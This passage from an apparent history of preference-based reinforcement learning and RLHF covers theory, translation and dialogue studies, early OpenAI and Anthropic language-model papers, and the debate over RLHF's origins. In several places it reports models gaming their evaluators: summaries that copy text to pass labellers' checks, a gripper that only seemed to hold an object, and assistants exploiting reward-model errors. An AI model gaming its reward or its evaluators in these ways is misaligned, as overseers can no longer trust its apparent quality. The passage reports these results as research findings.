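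### Rival accounts of what people compare

The regret model assumes that people know what the best behaviour would be. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) object that AI systems are often meant to help where people don't know this. In their example, a person wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly and wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left will reappear on the right. The person therefore prefers a clip in which the robot moves left. A program with a correct model of the grid, built on the assumption that the person understands the grid too, will infer that something valuable is on the left.

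Marklund and Van Roy instead assume that people take the rewards within a clip and add $V$, the future reward they expect from its last state, correctly or not:

$$\text{score}(\sigma) = \sum_{\sigma} r + V(s_{\text{last}}).$$

They call this score the bootstrapped return. The program learns $r$ and $V$ separately, so the mistake about the grid ends up in $V$, and $r$ still rewards only the treasure. Their proof assumes that some reward function can express the person's goals, and that the person prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it.

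Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) use a similar score in *SP3O*, a method for learning from clips without a reward model. They assume that people estimate how the policy they are watching would continue, which is easier than working out what the best policy would do. MacGlashan's participants also seemed to use the policy they were watching as their standard when they rewarded or punished a virtual dog.

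An alternative to finding a formula that describes people's preferences is to teach people to follow one. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this with the delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. When they displayed each clip's partial return or regret, people's answers moved towards the model based on that quantity. Teaching people to calculate the quantity themselves also worked, with ten participants in each group. However, when people trained on the delivery game then judged a different game, only the partial-return training carried over. The researchers suspected that learning about regret and then a new game had tired the participants. Changing the wording of the question helped only in some settings.

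These results cast some doubt on the idea that people have fixed preferences for an algorithm to collect. They also suggest that the earlier instructions to trainers mattered more than they had seemed to. Contractors in 2017 were told to ignore how an agent had got into its situation, which pushed them towards judging only the clip. Most researchers still assume partial return, which is simpler to use than the alternatives.

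### What researchers have proved

Before 2019, PbRL had no general guarantee of how quickly a learner improves. Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proved the first bound on the reward a learner loses while learning, but the bound holds only in the long run. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, gave the first guarantee for a limited number of comparisons.

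One version of their theorem has these assumptions:

- The task has $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps, and the best expected total reward from any state lies between 0 and 1.
- A simulator can start the agent in any state.
- If one policy is better than another, its runs win more than half of their comparisons. The margin is at least proportional to the difference in expected reward.
- If policy 1 is better than policy 2, and policy 2 is better than policy 3, then policy 1 beats policy 3 at least as reliably as either of the closer pairs.

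The algorithm then finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best, with probability at least $1-\delta$, using at most on the order of

$$\frac{H^2 S A}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{S}{\delta}$$

comparisons. It starts with the last step of the task and works backwards. In each state, it tries two actions, follows the best policy found so far for the remaining steps, and asks which run was better. It repeats this until one action has clearly won, and then moves to the step before.

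For a task with 100 states, four actions and ten steps, and with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives 4 million comparisons, leaving out the logarithmic factor and an unknown constant. Even the theoretical minimum for the hardest tasks of this size is on the order of 40,000. Practical methods need far fewer because they apply what they learn in one state to similar ones, whereas this algorithm treats each state separately. The theorem is more informative about how the number of comparisons grows. Halving the permitted error quadruples it. Xu and colleagues also showed that the learner can do without the simulator using about the same number of comparisons, though it must explore more.

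The third assumption excludes even some people who never make a mistake when comparing runs, so the theorem doesn't cover them. Suppose one policy earns 1 point a tenth of the time and otherwise nothing, while another always earns 0.01 points. The first earns ten times as much on average, but a person who always picks the run with more points will prefer the second policy's run 90 per cent of the time.

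Later proofs removed some of the restrictions. *Human-in-the-loop* (2022) covers learners that generalise between states. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that learning from preferences can have the same guarantee as learning from a numeric score at the end of each run. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026) concludes that preferences are statistically as efficient as direct rewards for problems with a single decision.

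*Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that starts with a set of old preferences and can then ask some new questions. Its method, posterior sampling for preference learning (PSPL), keeps probabilities for the possible rewards and effects of actions. In each round, it uses these probabilities to draw two plausible versions of the task, finds the best policy for each, runs each policy once and asks which run was better.

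PSPL uses two numbers to model the person who supplied the old preferences, one for how consistently they choose and one for how well they know the true reward. Akrour's Programming by Feedback had modelled only consistency. After $K$ rounds, the gap between PSPL's chosen policy and the best one is at most on the order of $\sqrt{S^2AH^3/K}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, so quadrupling the rounds halves the bound. The bound is also smaller when there are more old preferences or when the person who supplied them was more competent.

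The proof applies to small tasks with a finite number of states. For larger tasks, such as generating images, Agnihotri and colleagues used an approximation that requires estimates of the person's two numbers. The mathematics of PbRL is much more advanced than in 2017, but these theorems still don't show how many answers a deep network will need from real people.

### The boundary between PbRL and RLHF

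Eyke Hüllermeier co-wrote both the 2012 paper that gave PbRL its formal framework and the Kaufmann survey. The decision to treat PbRL as part of RLHF therefore came partly from within the older field.

Kaufmann and colleagues distinguish PbRL, semi-supervised reinforcement learning and RLHF by type of feedback. PbRL covers comparisons and rankings of trajectories, states or actions. Semi-supervised reinforcement learning, which Christiano and Amodei promoted in 2016, covers ratings and approval. RLHF is the broader term and includes both, as well as signals that people give unintentionally. Kaufmann and colleagues present these distinctions as their own reading of how researchers use the terms.

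The survey itself mainly covers a narrower group of methods, in which human feedback alone defines the goal, a reward model learns from that feedback during training, and the agent doesn't have to wait for the person. The 2017 algorithm closely matches this description. This focus leaves out TAMER, whose trainer has to be present all the time, and the four methods in the Wirth survey that learned no utility function.

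Kaufmann and colleagues observe that for a long time hardly anyone learned policies directly from feedback, and that interest has only recently returned. Contrastive Preference Learning and SP3O are part of this revival. Assmus and colleagues call SP3O a PbRL algorithm, compare it with the evolutionary method that Busa-Fekete's group published in 2014, and test it on simulated robots and a language model.

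## From simulated robots to language models

Researchers at OpenAI first applied the 2017 method to text in September 2019, and by early 2022 the company was using it to train models for its customers. Since before 2017, other researchers had been working on dialogue and translation systems that learn from people's judgments. Their reasons were practical and had little to do with safety, but OpenAI drew on their work.

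### Feedback in dialogue and translation

A dialogue system has to decide what kind of remark to make next, but a good conversation is hard to define in numbers. Sugiyama, Meguro and Minami (2012), in *Preference-learning based inverse reinforcement learning for dialog control*, therefore estimated a reward function from pairs of dialogues, using annotators' ratings to determine which dialogue in each pair was better.

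Translation researchers wanted cheaper training data. Translation systems normally learn from sentences that people have already translated, but judging a translation is much easier than writing one. Artem Sokolov, Stefan Riezler and Tanguy Urvoy explored this idea at a conference in 2015 and in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation* (2016). "Bandit" refers to slot machines, where gamblers find out what their own machine pays but not what the others would have paid. In the same way, a user who reads one translation can judge only that one. *A Shared Task on Bandit Learning for Machine Translation* (2017) describes a competition on this problem.

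In most of the early experiments, a program supplied the feedback by comparing each translation with a human one. Feedback from real users proved harder to use. One system failed to learn from 148,000 star ratings that users of an online shop had given to translated product titles. Its developers suspected that the ratings were unreliable, so *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) studied how to collect better ones. Sixteen students rated 800 translations from 1 to 5, and another fourteen compared the same translations in pairs.

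The researchers measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was 0.23 for ratings and 0.24 for comparisons. Correcting for raters who generally gave high or low marks raised agreement on ratings to 0.28, but comparisons cannot be corrected this way. Keeping only the most consistent participants raised agreement to 0.51 for ratings and 0.39 for comparisons, but left only eight raters and five comparers.

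Kreutzer and colleagues then trained one reward model on the ratings and another, using the Bradley–Terry formula, on the comparisons. The model trained on ratings predicted translation quality better. Training a translation system with it raised the system's BLEU score, a standard measure of overlap with human translations, by more than one point.

Christiano's group had found the opposite, that people were much more consistent when they compared clips than when they scored them. The material may explain the difference. Two translations of a sentence can differ by a few words and both contain mistakes, and the students found such pairs hard to judge. They also rated a fixed set of translations, so they didn't have to adjust their standards as a system improved.

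In *Sequence Tutor* (2016), Natasha Jaques and colleagues tried to improve a model that had learned to write melodies by rewarding it for following rules of music theory. To preserve what it had learned from real music, they used "KL control", a branch of control theory in which an agent collects reward while staying close to an earlier policy. Jaques and another group of colleagues later applied related methods to conversation in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019). "Implicit" means that the system picks up signs of approval from the conversation itself instead of asking for a rating.

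### The first experiments at OpenAI

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues started with GPT-2, a language model with 774 million weights that had learned to predict text from the web. They trained it on four tasks. Two were to continue a passage from a novel, one in a happy tone and the other with vivid physical description. The other two were to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. For each comparison, a paid labeller picked the best of four outputs.

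The style tasks needed only 5,000 answers each. Labellers preferred the fine-tuned model's text to the original model's 88 per cent of the time for tone and 86 per cent for description. Collecting more answers did not clearly improve the results.

Ziegler and colleagues collected up to 60,000 answers from labellers for each kind of summary. Labellers preferred the resulting summaries to human-written ones 96 per cent of the time on Reddit posts and 84 per cent on news. The researchers found this worrying, because the model had mostly learned to copy. On news articles, 98 per cent of its sentences came straight from the source. Labellers liked the article's first three sentences even more than the model's summaries.

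Copying made the summaries more accurate. The researchers checked 30 news summaries and found 29 accurate, compared with 19 from a model trained on human-written summaries. But labellers may also have used copying as a quick test of accuracy, in which case the model had learned to pass that test. The simulated gripper had similarly fooled its evaluators by only appearing to hold an object.

The researchers had first asked labellers for scores from 1 to 10. The scores drifted during training as the labellers got used to the changing model, much as TAMER's trainers had raised their standards.

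### What changed in the method

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is the policy, the text so far is the state and the next token is the action. Each action simply adds the chosen token to the text, so unlike a robot, the model has no unknown environment to explore. People judge a complete answer instead of a short clip from a longer run, and the reward model gives that answer a single score.

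A person compares a language model's answers to the same prompt, so the answers start from the same state, which the clips compared in the 2017 paper almost never did.

Preference-based training is harder to apply to language models because they have so many possible answers. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence, 2020) gives the example of a system that chooses from 30,000 tokens and writes up to 100 of them, which allows $30{,}000^{100}$ outputs. The 2017 agents began with random behaviour, but a model that picked random tokens would practically never write a readable sentence, so training starts from a model that already writes fluently.

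A fluent model can lose this ability if it only maximises the reward model's score. When Ziegler and colleagues tried this on the happy-tone task, the model produced strings such as "easily easily easily!" They prevented it with the penalty from Jaques's work. Let $x$ be the prompt, $y$ the answer, $r(x,y)$ the reward model's score, $\rho$ the original model and $\pi$ the model in training. The reward becomes

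$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)},$$

and training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest average $R$. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far $\pi$ has moved from $\rho$. The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving.

If training makes a summary ten times as likely as it was under the original model, the logarithm of that ratio is 2.30. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the value used for news articles, the summary loses 0.23 points of reward. Training will make the summary that much more likely only if the reward model rates it clearly above the alternatives.

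The penalty also keeps the model's answers varied and close to the text the reward model learned from. In the style tasks, it was also part of the goal, because labellers judged only style and the penalty kept the text coherent.

A programming error showed how little the penalty contributes to good behaviour. The error reversed the sign of the reward, but the model still wrote fluent English. Labellers had been instructed to rate sexually explicit text as very bad, so the model learned to write only that. The researchers noticed the problem only after training had finished, because they had been asleep while it ran.

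The best possible policy under this reward has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \rho(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

A smaller $\beta$ moves more probability to the highest-scoring answers. Wirth's 2016 method used an update of the same form but measured each change from the previous round's policy, whereas here the reference policy stays fixed.

### Better summaries, and too much optimisation

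A year later, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues returned to Reddit posts with larger models and closer supervision of the labellers. In 2019, as in the 2017 experiments, labellers had worked while the model trained, which made careless work hard to catch. This time the researchers collected comparisons in large batches, retrained the model between batches, and gave labellers detailed instructions and regular feedback. Labellers agreed with the researchers 77 per cent of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another.

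A model with 1.3 billion weights, trained on 64,832 comparisons, wrote summaries that people preferred to the Reddit users' own 61 per cent of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries, the figure was 43 per cent. Some of this advantage arose because the models trained on comparisons wrote longer summaries. After a correction for length, people still preferred the summaries of a 6.7-billion-weight model about 65 per cent of the time.

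The comparison is less fair than it looks, because collecting the human feedback took thousands of hours of paid work. Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to put the same effort into collecting excellent summaries for a model to imitate, so they could not tell whether paying people to compare summaries was the better use of the money.

They also measured what happens when the penalty is too weak. They trained a series of models against one reward model, allowing each to move further from its starting point than the last, and asked people to judge the results. The summaries improved at first and then got worse, while the reward model's scores kept rising. Eventually, people preferred the summaries that the reward model rated lower. The Atari agents trained on a frozen reward model in 2018 had failed in the same way.

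### Assistants

Unlike a summarising model, an assistant has to handle whatever people ask. Anthropic, founded in 2021 by former OpenAI researchers, chose such an assistant as a test case for alignment in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021). The paper did not yet use reinforcement learning, and Anthropic collected its roughly 6,000 human comparisons only to evaluate models.

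The main experiments in "A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment" (2021) compared preference models, which learn to tell better from worse, with models that imitate good examples. Preference models had a large advantage when quality was a matter of degree, as with summaries, and little or none when an answer was simply right or wrong, as with code that either passes its tests or fails.

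Askell and colleagues reduced the number of new human comparisons they needed by first training their preference models, another name for reward models, on existing judgments. These included votes on Stack Exchange and Reddit and reversed vandalism on Wikipedia. Wirth and Fürnkranz had already used annotated chess games to save human effort.

OpenAI's InstructGPT followed in March 2022. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained GPT-3 in three steps:

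1. About 40 contractors wrote model answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts, some from OpenAI's customers and some from the contractors.
2. The contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned from the rankings.
3. The model from the first step practised on 31,000 customer prompts, using the reward model's score and a penalty for moving away from its starting point.

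Ranking four answers yields six pairs and ranking nine yields 36, so the reward model had at least 198,000 pairs to learn from. Ouyang and colleagues called the third step a "bandit environment", the term translation researchers had used.

Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT's answers 85 per cent of the time. InstructGPT also invented facts about half as often in tasks such as summarising, where answers should use only information from the prompt. People who had supplied no training data had much the same preferences.

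Only part of the improvement in these figures came from the comparisons, because InstructGPT had also learned from the contractors' written answers. Training on those answers alone brought a clear improvement, and reinforcement learning added another. The trained model did worse than GPT-3 on several standard language tests, but the researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the reinforcement learning step.

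InstructGPT also generally did what users asked, even when the request was harmful. Contractors had put helpfulness first during training. When told to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT produced more toxic text than GPT-3.

A month later, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained models to be both helpful and harmless. Paid workers chatted with Anthropic's models and chose between two answers at every turn. To collect helpfulness data, they asked for assistance and picked the better answer, producing about 118,000 comparisons. To collect harmlessness data, they tried to provoke harmful answers and picked the more harmful one, producing about 44,000.

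The model trained on both sets was helpful and much harder to provoke into harmful answers than one trained for helpfulness alone. But workers always steered the harmlessness conversations towards the worse answer, so those conversations contained few examples of good behaviour. Bai and colleagues thought this had made training harder and advised others to collect the data differently. Early games of Pong had skewed the 2017 reward model for a similar reason.

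For about five weeks, Anthropic retrained its preference models and assistants roughly once a week and let the workers talk to the new versions. The assistant improved considerably, and workers preferred its answers to those of professional writers about 57 per cent of the time, though the researchers warned against drawing strong conclusions from this comparison.

Workers also often preferred answers with web links that didn't work. Checking a link takes seconds, so they probably missed subtler errors too. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers on only about 63 per cent of comparisons.

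To see how far they could trust a preference model, the researchers split the data in half and trained a separate model on each half. They then trained an assistant with one model and scored it with the other. The two models' scores matched for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used in training gave higher scores than the independent one, because the assistant had begun to exploit the training model's errors.

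### Who carried the method over, and whom they cited

All five papers have authors who had also worked on the 2017 paper:

| Paper | Task | Human judgments | Authors shared with the 2017 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Style and summaries | 5,000 or 60,000 per task | Brown, Amodei, Christiano |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Summaries | 64,832 | Amodei, Christiano |
| Askell and colleagues | Assistant | About 6,000, for evaluation | Brown, Amodei |
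| Ouyang and colleagues | Following instructions | Rankings for 33,000 prompts | Christiano, Leike |
| Bai and colleagues | Assistant | About 162,000 | Brown, Amodei |

All five also give safety or alignment as a purpose, usually together with usefulness. Ziegler and colleagues considered learning from preferences important for both capability and safety, and argued that safety methods such as recursive reward modelling require people and models to communicate in language. Stiennon and colleagues admitted that a bad summary does little harm, but expected the mistakes of more powerful systems to be harder to notice and more dangerous.

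Ouyang and colleagues presented InstructGPT as part of a programme to align AI with human intentions. They also argued that the training made commercial sense, because the final run used less than 2 per cent of the computing that had gone into GPT-3 but helped customers more than making the model a hundred times larger.

The papers give different accounts of where the method came from. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues credited Christiano's group for the comparisons and Jaques for the penalty. They also cited Kreutzer's study of translation ratings. They wrote that learning from people had a long history, but did not cite TAMER or the preference research of Akrour, Wilson or Wirth.

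Stiennon and colleagues followed Ziegler's paper and another from 2019, in which Florian Böhm and colleagues learned a reward for news summaries from human ratings. They traced reward modelling to research on ranking search results, including the paper by Joachims that Akrour had used in 2011. They cited the 2017 preferences paper only as "a related line of research". The InstructGPT paper states that RLHF was originally developed for simulated robots and Atari games, citing the 2017 paper, and that its later use on text was influenced by work on dialogue and translation.

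Kreutzer and colleagues, in turn, cited both TAMER and the 2017 paper in May 2018, and the 2019 dialogue paper by Jaques's group also cited the 2017 paper. In their later overview, Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence objected that OpenAI's text papers recommended comparisons without evaluating how reliable they were. This objection is only partly fair. Both papers reported how often labellers agreed, but neither included a controlled test of comparisons against ratings like the one the translation researchers had run.

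### When the name appeared

Researchers used varying terms for the method before it had a fixed name. In 2018, Kreutzer and colleagues wrote that "RL from human feedback is a growing area". OpenAI called its approach "reward learning" in 2019 and described training with "human feedback" in 2020. By June 2021, an overview by Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence had "reinforcement learning from human feedback" in its title, but not the abbreviation "RLHF".

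Askell and colleagues used the abbreviation RLHF in a December 2021 paper and cited the 2017 preferences paper for it. The InstructGPT paper did the same in March 2022, and Anthropic put the full phrase, "reinforcement learning from human feedback," in a paper's title that April. Christiano's group had not used that name for its method, so the name became attached to the 2017 paper more than four years later.

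### Preferences without a reward model

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), usually shortened to DPO, removed both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. It starts from the formula for the best policy under the penalty. Solving that formula for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Two answers to the same prompt share that term, so it cancels when one compares them. The Bradley–Terry probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

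$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \text{logistic}\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\rho(y_1\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\rho(y_2\mid x)}\right).$$

Training adjusts the language model itself until these probabilities fit people's choices. If $\beta$ is 1 and training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved the probability of the other, the formula gives the person's choice a probability of 80 per cent. Contrastive Preference Learning uses a similar substitution for longer sequences of actions.

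In the original tests, DPO performed as well as RLHF or better, with hardly any tuning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) attributes DPO's appeal to simpler and more stable training. The 2023 paper left open whether DPO works as well on unfamiliar prompts as an explicit reward model does, and whether too much training harms it as Stiennon and colleagues had observed.

### Human preferences in current training

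Developers have also replaced some human judgments with those of AI models. For *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic collected human comparisons only for helpfulness and used the judgments of an AI model following written principles for harmlessness. The training method otherwise stays much the same.

Lambert's 2026 book on RLHF divides post-training into learning from example answers, learning from preferences, and learning from rewards that a program can verify. Verifiable rewards are the newest kind and suit tasks such as math problems with known answers or code that has to pass tests. A programmer writes the scoring rule, as in reinforcement learning before RLHF, so nobody has to compare answers. Preference training mainly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to measure, such as how clear an explanation is or how useful a summary is.

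## The claim that RLHF came out of AI safety research

People who make this claim usually credit one person, Paul Christiano. In the 2023 podcast episode *Paul Christiano*, Dwarkesh Patel introduced him as the leading AI safety researcher and said he had led the invention of RLHF at OpenAI. In a profile that year, TIME called him one of RLHF's "principal architects" and one of the most respected researchers in alignment, the field of trying to make AI systems behave as their creators intend.

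Christiano told TIME that RLHF had two sources. One was his own thinking about how to solve alignment, in which RLHF was an early and natural step. The other was earlier research, "especially in robotics", on learning reward functions for tasks that are hard to specify, though normally in much simpler settings.

Peter Stone and Brad Knox, who developed TAMER, give a different account of RLHF's origins. In Sony AI's *Sights on AI* (2023), Stone said that RLHF may seem new but isn't, and that Knox, his former student, was arguably one of the first to pioneer it, with a paper in 2008. Knox's staff page at UT Austin, where both men work, also calls his RLHF research pioneering. In his undated Future of Life Institute profile, Knox writes that his dissertation pioneered the RLHF approach.

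Knox wrote that profile for an organisation concerned with existential risk from AI, the same one that had given Christiano's blog a grant. He recalls ending his dissertation defence by discussing RLHF's potential to help people align AI with their interests. He writes that he was already thinking about alignment as a postdoctoral researcher, though not explicitly about existential risk. The TAMER papers gave other reasons for the work, mainly the drawbacks of learning by trial and error and the wish to let people without programming skills teach agents.

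### How research papers tell the history

Recent papers disagree too, mostly in a sentence or two of background. According to *RLNVR* (2025), which is about training language models on signals such as user engagement, Christiano and his co-authors pioneered RLHF and showed how to scale it to models like GPT-3. But GPT-3 appeared three years after their paper, which does not use language models. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) calls the 2017 method "RLHF" and cites the Wirth survey for methods "prior to RLHF", although the survey also covers the 2017 method.

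Other papers treat the method as older. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) gives PbRL and RLHF as two names for the same method, which would date RLHF to 2011 at the latest. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes RLHF as an extension of PbRL and cites Akrour's first paper. It adds that early PbRL mainly optimised policies directly, whereas modern RLHF learns a reward model. That description of early PbRL is wrong about Akrour, whose robot learned a score from the expert's rankings, and about most of the methods in the Wirth survey.

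Longer histories also differ on where RLHF began. Kaufmann and colleagues place the origin of RLHF "in its modern guise" in PbRL. Lambert, in the 2026 book, names TAMER as one of the first papers with a similar approach but describes the 2017 paper as "introducing RLHF". His history omits Akrour and Cheng because it concentrates on the work that led to ChatGPT. It also dates the turn to alignment to 2018, when Leike's group proposed reward models as a way to study alignment. Lambert describes reward models before then as a tool for solving reinforcement learning problems, but this description leaves out the safety argument in the 2017 paper.

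### The claim as an argument

RLHF came out of AI safety research in a strong sense only if today's RLHF descends from the 2017 paper, Christiano and his colleagues wrote that paper for safety reasons, and nobody else had an equivalent method or was about to develop one. If the last condition fails, safety researchers may still have produced the version that everyone uses, but the method didn't depend on them.

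The evidence for the descent is strong. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, a forum post defending his work, Christiano (2023) describes how OpenAI moved from games to text. In mid-2017 Alec Radford, a language-model researcher there, helped him build a prototype with LSTMs, an older type of neural network, but it didn't look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI around the same time and in 2018 started a larger team, which finished its first project on language models in 2019. After Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over and the team produced the summarisation paper. Some of its members then began to apply the results in products. Ryan Lowe eventually led this effort, which resulted in InstructGPT. According to OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT, which Lambert quotes, the company trained ChatGPT with the same methods as InstructGPT, apart from slight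 differences in how it collected the data.

Natasha Jaques's research on melodies and the studies of dialogue and translation also contributed to this work, but its researchers and main procedure came from elsewhere.

Christiano has also explained his motive. He writes that before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI with expensive human evaluations. They therefore had little interest in what he considered the harder problem of what to do when people can't evaluate a system's actions properly. He wanted to remove the practical objection so that work on the harder problem could begin. At first he considered using answers from a program, which would have been enough to show that a learner could manage with a practical amount of feedback. Dario Amodei, his manager, persuaded him that real human feedback would be more convincing.

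This is a retrospective account by someone defending his own work, but Christiano's essays from before the experiments and the plan in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" contain much the same reasoning. The account is weaker evidence about the motives of the paper's five other authors, and the paper also gives practical reasons for the method that are unrelated to safety. Safety was a main reason for the work but not the only one.

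Whether an equivalent method already existed is harder to settle, because the origin of RLHF may mean the origin of the idea, a working method, use at scale or adoption in products.

### Four meanings of "origin"

The idea of training a program on people's judgments is clearly older than the safety research. Users of LambdaMOO rewarded and punished Cobot in 2000, and by 2011 Akrour's group had described how to learn a score from comparisons and train a policy on it. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) begins its history much earlier, with the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, which advised people to weigh a good or an evil by its probability. It continues through Jeremy Bentham's attempt to measure pleasure and pain, Frank Ramsey's work on probability and Richard Bellman's equations for optimal control.

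They want to show that RLHF inherited assumptions from each of these fields, such as that all preferences can be measured. Some economists dispute that assumption, partly because people also have preferences about their own preferences. Control theory added the assumption that a reward is stable, but people's preferences change. This history explains some of RLHF's weaknesses but has little bearing on who developed the method.

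TAMER, which learned from human trainers, is the strongest candidate for the first working method of this general kind. Unlike RLHF, it learns from approval instead of comparisons and ignores future approval. Knox reduced the second difference in his dissertation. According to a summary on his UT Austin pages, one chapter tests how far ahead an agent should look when it learns from human reward. It includes what Knox calls the first reported success with a high discount factor, which makes an agent give considerable weight to the future. If a working method has to use comparisons, the earliest candidates are Akrour's, although a program made the comparisons in most of the tests.

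The claim that RLHF came out of safety research is strongest when it refers to using the method at scale. In 2017 no one outside Christiano's group had trained deep networks on thousands of comparisons from paid workers, and OpenAI was also the first to apply the 2017 method to large language models. Christiano's group therefore has the better claim if RLHF must involve deep networks or language models, but the universities do if learning from human judgments is enough. Much of the disagreement between the published histories comes from which definition they use.

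RLHF reached products in 2022. Arize's *OpenAI on Reinforcement Learning With Human Feedback (RLHF)*, an interview with two of InstructGPT's creators, calls InstructGPT one of the first major applications of RLHF to large language models. Safety researchers had prepared the method, but OpenAI also wanted a model that customers could use, and by then a separate team was responsible for the product.

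### Who paid for the work

Public agencies funded most of the academic research. The US National Science Foundation and DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, supported the work on TAMER. The French National Research Agency and Symbrion, a European Union project on robots that can join together, supported Akrour's preference-based policy learning. The German Research Foundation and the European Union funded the Wirth survey. This money was for research on robots and machine learning, and researchers justified their work in those terms in the resulting papers.

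Researchers on the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind wrote the 2017 paper as employees whose job was to think about badly specified goals in capable systems.

Christiano also had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put much of its effort into risks from AI. The page *Paul Christiano* on the EA Forum, the movement's main forum, lists him as a technical advisor to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, but doesn't connect either organisation with the 2017 experiments.

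A funder's purpose is only indirect evidence of why researchers chose a problem. The US Army Research Laboratory co-developed Deep TAMER, and Machine Design's *Good Robot, Bad Robot* (2018) presented it as a way for human operators to give autonomous robots feedback in real time. But for Stone, Deep TAMER continued research that he and Knox had begun ten years earlier with a Tetris agent.

### How soon others would have arrived

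Christiano told Patel he was fairly sure that RLHF would have happened at some point without him, so his work was "mostly a case of acceleration". In the comments on his 2023 post, he wrote that OpenAI's researchers had developed RLHF before it mattered commercially, and that somebody would have developed it once it did. He added that by then the method might have taken a different form, because language models might have become good enough to predict people's judgments without newly collected data.

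Several academic projects were close to the 2017 paper's method. Wirth's 2016 method already had much the same structure, but without deep networks. Deep TAMER appeared three months after the 2017 paper, though it relied on approval instead of comparisons. Researchers had been trying to train translation systems on users' judgments since 2015. Julia Kreutzer and her colleagues trained a reward model on comparisons of translations, but it is less useful as evidence of independent work because their 2018 paper cites the 2017 one.

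The first PbRL papers appeared six years before the 2017 experiments, but for part of that time academics lacked the tools to scale the method up. Deep reinforcement learning only began to succeed at Atari games in 2013, so the avoidable delay was at most about four years. The gap is therefore weaker evidence than it might seem that academics would never have scaled the method up.

Events after 2017 are better evidence that others would have been slow. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued that no other capabilities-focused laboratory except Anthropic had set up its own RLHF system between the releases of GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He discounted Anthropic because so many of its staff had come from OpenAI. Habryka put the interval at a year and a half, but it was closer to two and a half years, which strengthens his argument.

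DeepMind is another exception. Lambert's list of early uses of RLHF includes DeepMind's GopherCite, which supports its answers with citations, and Sparrow, a dialogue agent. But DeepMind researchers had co-written the 2017 paper, so all three companies employed people who had worked on it. This might mean that few outsiders saw the method's value, or that outsiders had no reason to invest in it until ChatGPT showed how popular the result could be.

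Christiano named John Schulman as someone who would have developed RLHF anyway. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning, turned to language models after GPT-3 and, Christiano believed, led the team that built ChatGPT. Habryka didn't accept the example, because Schulman was also concerned about safety. Habryka thought Schulman would have stayed away from RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it was removing obstacles to commercial use. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

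Lambert recalls that in 2023, even after ChatGPT's success, many companies doubted that they needed RLHF, and many people thought it was enough to train a model on examples of good answers. Groups that published their models openly often couldn't afford the data, which cost between $100,000 and $1 million. Lambert thinks the companies that adopted RLHF early gained an advantage.

Without the 2017 paper, researchers would probably have trained deep networks on human feedback within a year or two anyway, given how close Deep TAMER came. The delay for language models could have been longer, but any estimate of its length is a guess, because nearly everyone who first trained language models on human feedback had some connection to the group behind the 2017 paper.

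### Whether RLHF counts as safety work

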